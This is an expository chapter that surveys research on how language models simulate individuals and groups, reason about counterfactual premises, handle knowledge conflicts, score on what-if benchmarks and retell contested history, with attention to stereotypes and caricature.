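A model has less need to guess from a person's group if the prompt describes that person in detail. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers then prompted a model to answer each question as each person, withholding that person's own answer to it. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the simulated answers matched the real ones as follows.

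| Basis for the prediction | Answers that match |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version became known for a figure of 85%, which *AI Awareness* (2025) repeats along with the claim that interviews reduce demographic bias. That figure measured accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks apart. On the same scale, interviews now score 87% (69.4 ÷ 79.5), but predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%.

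The claim about bias holds for some traits but not others. With demographic prompts, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups. Using interviews and survey answers together cut this gap to 5.2 points, which equals the difference in the groups' own consistency. Using interviews alone left the political gap at 6.9 points, a change that could be due to chance, and widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points.

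Park and colleagues also tested directly for stereotyping by checking whether a simulation agreed more with the person or with a prediction based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. When the prompt contained a short self-description, the simulations agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. When it contained the interview and survey answers, they agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

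Some of this improvement comes from finding answers in the interview transcripts. Although the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview, the answer to about one question in ten still appears in the transcripts. For another four in ten, the transcripts contain clues to the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Inferring an answer from such clues goes beyond repeating a group average, but it concerns facts about the person's actual life.

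The gains disappeared when participants made choices with real money at stake. In five economic games, predictions from interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as assigning everyone the average choice. The researchers also ran five experiments in which people saw one of two versions of a situation. These experiments come closer to a what-if question because they measure the effect of changing the situation. The simulations predicted well which experiments would have larger effects, but typically overestimated the effects by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for demographic prompts.

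For a what-if question about a particular woman, an interview supplies many of the background facts required for abduction, which are the facts that should carry over. But it describes only the life she has had. If the question is what she would think had she grown up on a farm, some of what she said no longer applies, and the transcript does not show which parts. The model again has to fill in the rest from what people write about farms.

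### Training on survey answers

Developers can also correct a model's picture of groups by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a chosen set of data. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled about 70,000 examples from American opinion surveys. Each example gives the percentages of a group who chose each answer to a question, so the model learns the whole spread of answers. They measured error by how much probability the model put on the wrong options and how far along the scale it would have to move to match the real answers. On questions outside the training data, this error was 32–46% lower than with the best alternative method. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.153 to 0.096, while a fresh sample of real respondents would score about 0.03.

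The training examples included no age groups, yet the model's predictions for age groups improved about as much as its predictions for groups it had trained on. A model that had only memorised a table of percentages could not do this.

Fine-tuning can also restore the variety of answers within a group. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question agree. If 70% of a group favours a policy and 30% opposes it, this chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. For a model that answers "favour" 99% of the time, it is 0.98, which is 1.7 times the group's figure. Before fine-tuning, three of the four small models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large surveys. After fine-tuning on enough survey data, all four had ratios close to 1.

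Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's figure and the group's cannot exceed the square root of the model's excess prediction error. So as the model's predictions approach the best possible, its variety must approach the group's. This agrees with the earlier point that the training objective penalises a model for dropping a minority view. With too little data, however, fine-tuning can leave a model too uniform or too varied.

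One objection is that fine-tuning works by adding accurate group answers to the model's training data. This makes the model a better record of actual opinion, but surveys don't record how people would have answered had they led different lives. Fine-tuning also doesn't always improve predictions of group differences. In Baltimore, fine-tuned models were better at predicting which questions would divide opinion, with a rank correlation of about 0.44 instead of 0.31, but no better at predicting differences by place, race or employment. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' answers to the same questions it would be tested on. Its accuracy was 75.2% when it also had the person's interview and survey answers, and 62.2% when it had only demographic traits.

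### Learning the counterfactual procedure

None of this shows that a model can reason from a changed premise. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied that ability in a setting where every what-if question has a correct answer. They trained small models from scratch on sequences of number pairs, x and y, produced by the rule

y = βx + u,

where β is the same throughout a sequence and u is a random amount specific to each pair. At the end of the sequence, a marker points back to one pair and gives a new value of x. The model has to output what y would have been for that pair.

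This requires Pearl's three steps. Say β is 2 and the marker points to the pair x = 3, y = 7. Abduction gives u = 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. Intervention replaces 3 with a new value, such as 5. Prediction gives 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A model that skipped abduction and used the average value of u, which is zero, would answer 10. Because β changes from one sequence to the next, the model also has to work it out from the other pairs.

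A 12-layer model with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 came close to the lowest possible error on new sequences. Three older types of network also learned the task but needed more examples in the sequence. A version without attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier in its input, did no better than always guessing the average. More varied training data reduced errors, even on sequences drawn differently from those in training. The numbers were new and had no familiar associations, so the models must have learned something like a procedure.

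However, the researchers had written the rule, so they could train the models on correct counterfactual answers, which ordinary text lacks. The study also used no natural language, and all the sequences shared the same causal structure.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, moved closer to ordinary problems by using short computer programs with a hidden number. In an example invented here, a program secretly picks a whole number r from 2 to 8 and returns x + r if r is below 5, or x × r otherwise. It returned 19 for x = 16, so r must be 3, and with x = 20 it would have returned 23. Hiding the number instead of stating it lowered the accuracy of strong 2025 models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet by 25–40%. One typical mistake was to assume an arbitrary value for the hidden number.

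Vashishtha and colleagues then trained smaller models, either by having them imitate a stronger model's worked solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Type of program | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
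| Several hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Loops, absent from training | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Imitation mostly taught the model to handle familiar programs. Reinforcement learning generalized further, including to word problems in plain English, although the training used only code. Accuracy on loops was still poor, at 8%, but many of the remaining errors seem to have been calculation mistakes, with the three steps in the right order.

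*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) is more directly relevant to the tests in which Yu and Zhou replaced familiar words with symbols. The researchers had language models write programs that define causal systems, gave the variables four-letter nonsense names, and ran the programs to get correct answers to questions about the systems. Training on these questions improved the models' causal reasoning about medical material they had not trained on, and about systems described in ordinary language. Associations between nonsense words are very unlikely to have produced that improvement.

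In all three studies, the prompt contained the causal rules or enough examples to work them out. A question about a milder Treaty of Versailles provides neither, so the model has to get its rules about economies and governments from the corpus. This may explain why *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found even leading models far from perfect on open-ended what-if questions and better on scientific ones, where stable laws often govern the outcome. A model that has learned the procedure can also still apply a bad rule. If it assumes that women choose lower-paid work, the biography it writes will repeat the stereotype even if it carries out all three steps correctly.

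### When a group difference is real

Sometimes the rule is accurate. In one of the Pew surveys that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used, 34% of Americans worried a lot about paying their bills, compared with 12% of those earning $100,000 or more. A model that reports this difference describes the two groups correctly, and omitting it would make its answers worse. GPT-4o-mini made that kind of error on a question about job worries. It gave the same answers for Hispanic Americans as for the average American, although about 23% of Hispanic respondents would have had to change their answer to match the national figures. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend calibrating models to measured differences, and warn that stressing race without such data leads to caricature.

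Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models are much better at estimating what percentage of a group would give each answer than at answering as the group's members. The larger Olmo model put 18.5% of the answers in the wrong place on average when it estimated the percentages directly, and 42.7% when it answered as individual members. The second error is worse than the 27.1% from giving every option an equal share. A user who wants to know about a real group difference is therefore better off asking for the percentages.

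But an average does not justify a claim about one person. Among the high earners, 12% worried a lot about bills, 43% a little and 45% not at all, so even the best guess about one of them would be wrong 55% of the time. In Park and colleagues' study, predictions from demographic traits were only slightly better than giving everyone the most common answer, even after fine-tuning. Knowing the group averages better would probably not help much, because people within a group differ too widely.

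A what-if question about one person is harder still. Suppose a woman worries a lot about her bills, and someone asks whether she would worry less if she earned $100,000. The Pew figures make a yes more plausible, but they compare different people. High earners are also more likely to own a home or have savings, which may account for part of the difference in worry. Her worry might come from a low wage, which a raise would fix, or from a parent's medical debts, which it might not. If a model answers from the group figures alone, its answer depends on the assumptions that she is typical of people at her current income and that a raise would make her typical of people who earn $100,000.

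## Whether answers follow the changed premise

If a model is asked what would have happened under a milder Treaty of Versailles, its answer should at least keep to that premise. An answer in which Germany pays the reparations of the actual treaty follows what the model learned in training instead. Researchers call a clash between a prompt and a model's learned facts a knowledge conflict, and they have studied such conflicts with logic puzzles, rewritten encyclopedia articles, and policies whose effects economists have measured.

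### Premises that contradict learned facts

If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use this question to show that a model must set aside one fact, that Paris is in France, while still using another, that the tower is in Paris. The expected answer, Italy, also depends on the convention that the tower's location in Paris stays fixed. A historian could object that an Italian Paris would not have hosted the French exhibition of 1889, for which Eiffel's company built the tower.

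The main test used everyday causes and effects. Each prompt told the model to assume one causal link, then asked a yes-or-no question about whether one event causes another, so guessing would get about half the questions right. These are the results for GPT-4o and for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, without any extra training.

| The premise | Example | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with learned facts | Heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
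| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts learned facts | Heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

When the premise contradicted what the models had learned, their answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes followed what they had learned. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Training it further on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added something new, but hardly helped when the premise contradicted learned facts.

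The right answers to some of these questions are debatable. The standard prompt also invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", so a model that relied on ordinary facts about rain was arguably following the prompt. A score near 50% therefore doesn't prove that the models couldn't follow the premise.

Logic puzzles remove most of this doubt because a conclusion either follows from the premises or doesn't. If all cats are Siamese and Tom is a cat, then Tom is Siamese, even though the first statement is false. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models from 2024 and early 2025 on such problems, with instructions to reason only from the stated premises. Average accuracy was 72% when the logic agreed with known facts and 58% when it conflicted with them. The gap grew to more than 30 points for some arguments involving negation,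 but it did not widen with longer chains of reasoning. People make the same kind of mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

When Joishy and colleagues had the models classify a conclusion as believable or not before judging whether it followed from the premises, the gap shrank from 14 points to 7. This involved no new training, so part of the original gap must have come from how the models processed the problem.

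Yamin and colleagues suspect that post-training is partly responsible, because developers reward assistants for sticking to the facts. To exclude its influence, they trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on what-if questions. These models made the opposite mistake, quickly learning to repeat the name in the premise but never becoming good at recognising when a premise was irrelevant. For example, such a model would answer "Canada" when asked where the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada.

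Mixing what-if questions into the training from the start brought accuracy close to 100%, even on the type of question that was hardest for the model. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning when to apply a premise, at least in a small artificial world. The training data needs to include cases where the premise matters and cases where it doesn't.

### Recall and familiarity

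A model that abandons a premise may be reciting an answer it remembers, or it may reason worse about unfamiliar things. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *MemoReason* by rewriting the openings of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones but kept the relationships between them, so that casualties still added up to the stated total and events stayed in order. Each question required the same reasoning as before. The correct answer changed with the details for some questions and stayed the same for others, and a third set of questions couldn't be answered from the passage.

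All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, they lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Only 1.0–3.2% of their wrong answers were the real-world ones, such as the actual date of a Moon landing, so reciting real facts can account for few of the errors. Familiar names and facts evidently help a model to reason, but Tighidet and colleagues have not established how.

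A further experiment replaced only some of the details, which makes it closer to a what-if question, where one fact about a familiar world changes and most others stay in place. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the passage became wholly invented, so a mixture of real and invented facts was harder for the models than pure fiction.

Models rely more on recall when a question resembles a text they have memorised. A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy who arrives in town on Friday and spends three days there can also leave on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday. They changed 29 other riddles in the same way and gave both versions of each riddle to nine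 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and to 100 people.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models often offered a clever solution where none was needed. To test whether memorization caused this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

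This is the clearest evidence in this area that models can follow familiar text instead of what a question states. However, the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles correctly. A what-if question that slightly changes a much-discussed one could cause the same error, but nobody can infer from riddles how often it would.

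### Scoring open-ended answers

Results on counterfactual reasoning have quickly become outdated. In early 2025, Chen, Singh and colleagues published *CounterBench*, a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions about chains of events with invented names such as "Ziklo". A typical question gives the chain and asks whether the last event would still occur without the first. GPT-4o got 52.8% right, and most other models were also close to the 50% expected from guessing. *The Illusion of What If* reports scores of 77–86% on the same test for six models from 2026.

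The invented names in that test cannot conflict with anything a model has learned, but the same six models also answered short questions from IfQA that suppose something false about the real world. They gave the expected answer 90–93% of the time. IfQA dates from 2023, so some of its answers may have been in their training data. Still, these scores make it hard to argue that current models generally ignore false premises in short questions.

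Open-ended questions remain harder. *The Illusion of What If* introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 such questions adapted from sources including Quora, an alternate-history forum and the *xkcd What If* website. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 combine the two. Instead of using reference answers, the benchmark has another model, GPT-5.4, grade each answer's reasoning from the premise to the consequences.

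Suppose an answer is that without smartphones, fewer people would have used the internet on the move, so ride-hailing apps would have grown more slowly. The grader splits the answer into claims and draws an arrow from one claim to another wherever the answer connects them. It labels each arrow with the type of connection and keeps only the arrows that express a cause, condition, result or consequence. This produces a graph of the causes and effects in the answer.

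The grader then checks each arrow separately. It accepts an arrow only if the answer clearly states both claims and presents one as leading to the other in the arrow's direction. Saying only that one happened after the other doesn't count, and the grader may not fill gaps from its own knowledge. The link score is the percentage of arrows accepted.

A second score comes from a list of criteria written for the question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise, explains the main mechanisms and admits uncertainty. The grader scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The final score is the average of the two scores after both are converted to a 100-point scale.

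One question supposes that American women had flown as combat pilots in the Second World War. A model answered that this would have brought a modest military benefit and a larger change in women's status after the war. The answer received 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 points on the five criteria, an average of 5, or 50 out of 100. If 15 of 20 arrows had passed, its link score would have been 75 and its final score 62.5.

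The answer got only 3 points for one criterion because it didn't explain what earlier change would have led the United States to admit women to combat. The grader wanted a backtracking counterfactual, and someone who prefers to keep the past fixed would not have deducted points for this omission.

| Model | Final score | Link score, science | Link score, history and society | Weak answers with premise drift |
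|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 | 64.4 | 49.5 | 35.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 52.3 | 64.9 | 49.4 | 38.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 38.6% |

Premise drift is when an answer returns to facts the premise removed, such as people checking their phones in a world without smartphones. The percentages in the last column cover only answers with a final score below 60, so they don't show how common drift was overall. Among these weak answers, missing or unsupported causal steps were more common than drift for every model, affecting 49–70% of answers.

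All six models had lower link scores on history and society than on science, but this difference depended partly on the prompt. When the researchers used a prompt designed for causal questions, GPT-5.5's link score rose to 68.3 on history and society and fell to 64.0 on science. The original difference may therefore reflect how explicitly the model stated its reasoning in each field, though the stability of physical laws could also contribute.

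The grading is reasonably reliable for what it measures. Its final scores correlated at 0.83 with those of human judges, compared with 0.94 between the judges, and replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 left the ranking of the models unchanged. However, the link score measures whether the answer supports a link, not whether the link is true. If an answer claimed that few women would have volunteered as pilots because women dislike danger, the link would pass because the answer states both the cause and the effect. The criteria might penalise the claim as unsupported, but WhatIfBench does not measure stereotypes.

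### Expectations about policy

Researchers can check the answers to some what-if questions. When one region adopts a policy and a similar region does not, economists can estimate what would have happened without the policy. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 policies with published estimates and tested four models on each, using five versions of the prompt and ten repetitions, for a total of 8,000 trials. The paper classified each published result as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive, depending on what an informed layperson would expect.

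In one counter-intuitive result, daycare centres in Israel began to fine parents who picked up their children late, and lateness increased. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time and now treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. The models had to choose whether lateness would have increased, decreased or shown no significant change if the centres had not introduced the fine. They chose the correct answer, "decrease", in 39% of trials, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

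He attributes such failures to an intuitive expectation, here that penalties deter people. A model that relies on this expectation will answer that lateness would have increased without the fine, even if it has processed a description of the study. But a model can also give this answer because the question is about the absence of the policy.

| What the model believes about the fine | Answer if it reads the question correctly | Answer if it overlooks the "not" |
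|---|---|---|
| It increased lateness, as the study found | Decrease (correct) | Increase (wrong) |
| It reduced lateness, as people expect | Increase (wrong) | Decrease (correct by accident) |

A wrong answer alone can't show which mistake the model made. Asking separately what the fine did to lateness would.

On questions with three possible answers, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 points when the result was obvious, but by only 13.8 points, from 70.0% to 83.8%, when it was counter-intuitive. He concludes that the first step of the reasoning often contains the intuitive expectation, and later steps only partly correct it. The table suggests another reason for the smaller gain. Working through the problem should help a model notice the "not" in every case, but it won't correct a false belief about the policy unless the model also recalls the evidence.

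The models also tended to repeat their errors. On the counter-intuitive questions with three options, taking the majority answer from ten trials raised accuracy only from 69.0% to 71.9%. If each trial independently had a 69% chance of being correct, the majority answer would be correct about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Asking several times is therefore a poor way to detect a mistaken expectation.

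Other results in the study suggest that intuition was not the main obstacle. Averaged over all prompts, accuracy on questions with three options was 68.2% for obvious results and 69.0% for counter-intuitive ones. GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% on the counter-intuitive questions, compared with 43.2% for the older GPT-4.1. A misleading prompt lowered accuracy more than the type of result did. When the prompt mentioned analysts who thought the policy had no effect, accuracy on the counter-intuitive questions fell from 70.0% to 41.6%.

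The classification is uncertain. Three annotators predicted the outcomes of all 40 policies, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They got 63–65% right, while the models averaged 79.6%. But the models' average includes 14 yes-or-no questions, on which they scored 98.7%. The correct answer to all 14 was "no", so a model that always said no would have scored 100% on them.

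A study's citation count did not predict whether the models got its result right. He takes this as evidence against the view that models merely repeat causal facts from text, since a famous result should be easier to repeat. The evidence is weak because all 40 studies were prominent enough that they were probably in the training data. Comparing famous studies with obscure ones would be more informative.

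*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that includes many less famous results. It tested 19 models on 1,807 questions about effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. The best models got about 84% right, but GPT-5.2 got 73%, far below its score on the 40 policies. The tests have different answer options, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that knowing the study may help after all.

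The models did especially badly when a policy or event had made no significant difference, recognising this only 19% of the time on average. Many what-if questions have this answer. Models also relied too much on precedent. When the prompt described a related study from another setting that found the opposite effect, average accuracy was 44.3%, about 11.5 points lower than when the prompt left the study out. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 80.6% of these cases right, so not all models share this weakness.

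### From an expectation to a stereotype

If a model repeats a social stereotype in a what-if answer and the user's prompt doesn't contain it, the model is drawing on expectations it learned, not only on the premise and the facts in the prompt. For example, the premise that an applicant had been a woman includes no information about what women are like, so the model has to supply any stereotype about women itself.

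But most expectations have nothing to do with social groups. Predicting that fines will deter late parents, or that heavy rain will shrink deserts, doesn't stereotype anyone. Even a consistent bias can concern something else, such as political ideology. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examined economic effects that supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would predict differently. Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the published result matched the interventionist prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way.

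Part of that difference can be explained without bias. The published results favoured the interventionist prediction in 57.7% of cases, and when the models chose either side's prediction, they chose the interventionist one about 59.5% of the time. Someone who knew nothing and guessed at that rate would be right in 59.5% of the cases where the interventionist prediction was correct and 40.5% of the others. The direction of the wrong answers is a better guide to bias, and on average they leaned only slightly towards intervention. Whatever its cause, this bias concerns economic policy and is not evidence of stereotypes about people.

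The tests also mainly check for expectations that override a premise or a documented result, but a stereotype can also enter where the premise leaves something open. According to the answer about women combat pilots, for example, they might have flown transport, reconnaissance and anti-submarine missions, "and eventually fighters or bombers", although the question had already specified that they were combat pilots. The grader objected that the answer mixed transport flights with combat roles.

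That order could be premise drift, since the American women who flew military aircraft during the war had non-combat roles, such as delivering planes. It could also be a sensible forecast that commanders would have introduced women gradually, or a stereotype that women are better suited to supporting roles. A researcher can't tell which from one answer, but could ask the same question many times about women and about a group of men whom the armed forces had also kept out of combat flying. If the men in the answers went straight to fighters while the women started with transport planes, a general expectation of gradual change would not explain the difference.

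## Alternative histories and retold pasts

The question about women combat pilots changed one policy in one war. Many historical what-ifs change much more, such as who won the war or whether an empire ever existed, and the answers are especially hard to judge. As with any what-if, there is no record of the alternative outcome, but here the model's training text also describes how events really ended, so hindsight can shape a story whose characters could not have had it. The alternate histories in that text also reflect their writers' habits.

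### How people write alternate history

Writers of alternate history favour wars as subjects. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) notes that much of the fiction and criticism from the genre's boom around 2010 concerned the American Civil War or the Second World War. He also summarises the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher's account, in which the genre grew out of theological arguments about divine providence and later turned to military and economic history.

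Historians disagree about the value of counterfactual history. E. H. Carr dismissed it in 1961 as a parlour game. Richard Evans argued in *Altered Pasts* (2013) that its writers tend to pick the outcomes they would have liked, and give leaders and battles too much weight and slower social and economic forces too little. He also objected to stories that run for decades after the change, because every step depends on the one before. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has about an 11% chance of happening.

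Defenders reply that historians cannot explain anything without counterfactuals. Anyone who says that the Treaty of Versailles helped Hitler to power implies that his rise would have been less likely without it. In *Virtual History* (1997), Niall Ferguson proposed that historians limit themselves to alternatives that surviving documents show people at the time seriously considered. Counterfactuals in economic history need not involve famous leaders. In 1964, Robert Fogel calculated what it would have cost to move American goods by water and wagon instead of rail, and concluded that the economy of 1890 would have been only a few per cent smaller without railways.

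A language model learns from both careful and careless alternative histories. If it picks up the genre's usual plots, it may attribute a century of change to one general's death, even when the user asked about grain prices. Stories about generals and presidents also tend to give women, peasants and colonised peoples small roles, so a model that follows them may show these groups having no influence on events.

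Wilkens is more hopeful, and argues that researchers could generate many versions of an altered past and treat the spread of results as a new kind of evidence about causes. But the spread describes texts, so a second war could follow a Confederate victory in 70 of 100 generated histories even if its real chance was only 10%.

### Retelling events that happened

An alternative history starts from an account of real history, and errors in that account carry over. Several studies have tested language models' accounts of real history, but not their alternatives to it, so these studies are only indirect evidence about what-if answers.

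Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, looked for caricature, meaning a portrayal that is recognisable as a given viewpoint and exaggerates its supposed traits. They collected 197 events from 2000 to early 2025 and gave each two personas, one directly affected and one at a distance. For a gold mine collapse in Afghanistan, these were a survivor and a government official. GPT-4o described every event as each persona in turn and without a persona.

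To test whether the viewpoints were recognisable, the researchers trained a program to tell the persona answers from the plain descriptions. It was right 92.3% of the time for directly affected personas and 94.9% for the others. To measure exaggeration, they had GPT-4o speak as each persona without mentioning an event. Words typical of these speeches marked one end of a scale, and words typical of the plain descriptions marked the other. An answer scored higher for exaggeration the closer its language was to the persona end. The average scores were as follows.

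| Model | Directly affected | Indirectly affected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.458 | 0.384 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.488 | 0.404 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.497 | 0.391 |

If the differences followed a bell curve, the directly affected persona would have scored higher in about two-thirds of the events for GPT-4o. The answers did not differ significantly in toxic language, so a filter for insults would not have caught the pattern.

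A higher score may not indicate distortion. A survivor of a mine collapse has more reason than an official to talk about the experience, and the study did not compare the models' output with testimony from real survivors. Lamia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can mistake an expressive style for exaggeration. Their result shows that the role influenced the models' output more when the speaker was close to the event, but not that this influence was stronger than it would be in real people.

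In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) wrote two short accounts of each of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, one following mainstream scholarship and the other a distorted version promoted by a government or political movement. Five medium-sized models then wrote about each event in 11 formats, and three other models judged which account each response was closer to.

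Under neutral prompts, the share of responses that the judges did not place closer to the mainstream account ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. Very few of these responses endorsed the distorted version outright. More often they left out or softened the worst facts, such as by calling a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". Softening made up 54.5% of such responses from GPT-4.1-mini, or roughly 6% of all its responses. Grok-3-mini more often presented the two accounts as equally valid. Social media posts and museum labels did worse than textbook passages and fact checks, perhaps because a short post has to leave something out.

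When the prompt asked for the distorted version, 80.7% to 96.9% of responses departed from the mainstream account. The models were following instructions, but a what-if question can also contain a slanted account of the past, and these results suggest that a model may build on it without objecting.

The figures for softening are approximate because the three judges gave the same detailed score only 59% of the time. No professional historian helped write the accounts or check the responses. Still, the finding matters for alternative histories because a model that understates a famine under colonial rule will also understate how different the country might have been without that rule.

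A model's account of the past can also depend on the language of the question. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, put 14 disputed statements to 13 models in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. One statement was that Transylvania had a predominantly Romanian population in 1918. Answers in Hungarian scored 0.38 for agreement with the overall consensus, on a scale from 0 to 1, although Hungary's 1910 census had recorded Romanian as the mother tongue of just over half the region's population. Answers in Russian scored 0.15 on the statement that Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were irrefutable.

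The format of the question also mattered, as models sometimes said yes to a statement and then gave it a low rating on a scale from 1 to 10. Part of this inconsistency is random. Across four identical runs, a model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time in only 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. Cocu and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to national narratives in the training text, which is plausible, but they did not examine that text. With only 14 statements, a slight change of meaning in translation could also affect the results. Still, a user who asks what would have happened if Transylvania had stayed Hungarian may get an answer that assumes a different population depending on the language of the question.

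### Writing without hindsight

Some what-if questions require a model to set aside what happened later. To say what a diplomat in 1913 would have done with different information, it has to ignore what it learned about 1914. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested a more basic skill, whether models could write like writers of that time.

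The researchers gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 examples from the period, and tried GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. They then used a program to estimate when each continuation was written. The table compares these estimates with those for real passages, where 0 means the two sets of dates had the same distribution.

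| Method | Difference from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted with one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |
| GPT-1914, trained on period text | 0.006 |

Prompting failed, even with more examples. Fine-tuning fooled the program, but the researchers suspected that human readers would be harder to fool. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which many writers at the time blamed on a fungus. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again to answer questions based on these passages. Expert readers first judged each answer on its own, which they found very difficult, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound.

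The researchers therefore showed a new group of experts four answers to each question and asked which one came from a real source. The experts picked the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the experts would have picked the real passage and the fine-tuned model's answer about equally often if they couldn't tell them apart. The experts did not judge GPT-1914, whose prose was less coherent, so the study does not show that training on period text produces convincing prose.

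The result for prompting is already out of date for style. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. For some questions, the model writes a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced, and another model compares it with the real passage and with weaker alternatives. Real passages average 90 points in this comparison, while GPT-4o scored 26.0, GPT-4.1 44.0 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4. When GPT-6 Astra was told to write something from 1884, a program that estimates when a text was written usually placed its prose within four years of that date.

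Underwood and colleagues report that the newest models still caricature the past by overplaying whatever separates it from the present. In the models' versions of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where those in the real novels would not, and women can become exaggeratedly pious. This finding comes from reading the answers rather than counting cases, but it is a direct observation of a stereotype about women in a model's historical writing. The models can often recognise the problem, as the reasoning models chose real passages over their own weak answers 71–84% of the time.

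### Models that have not read the ending

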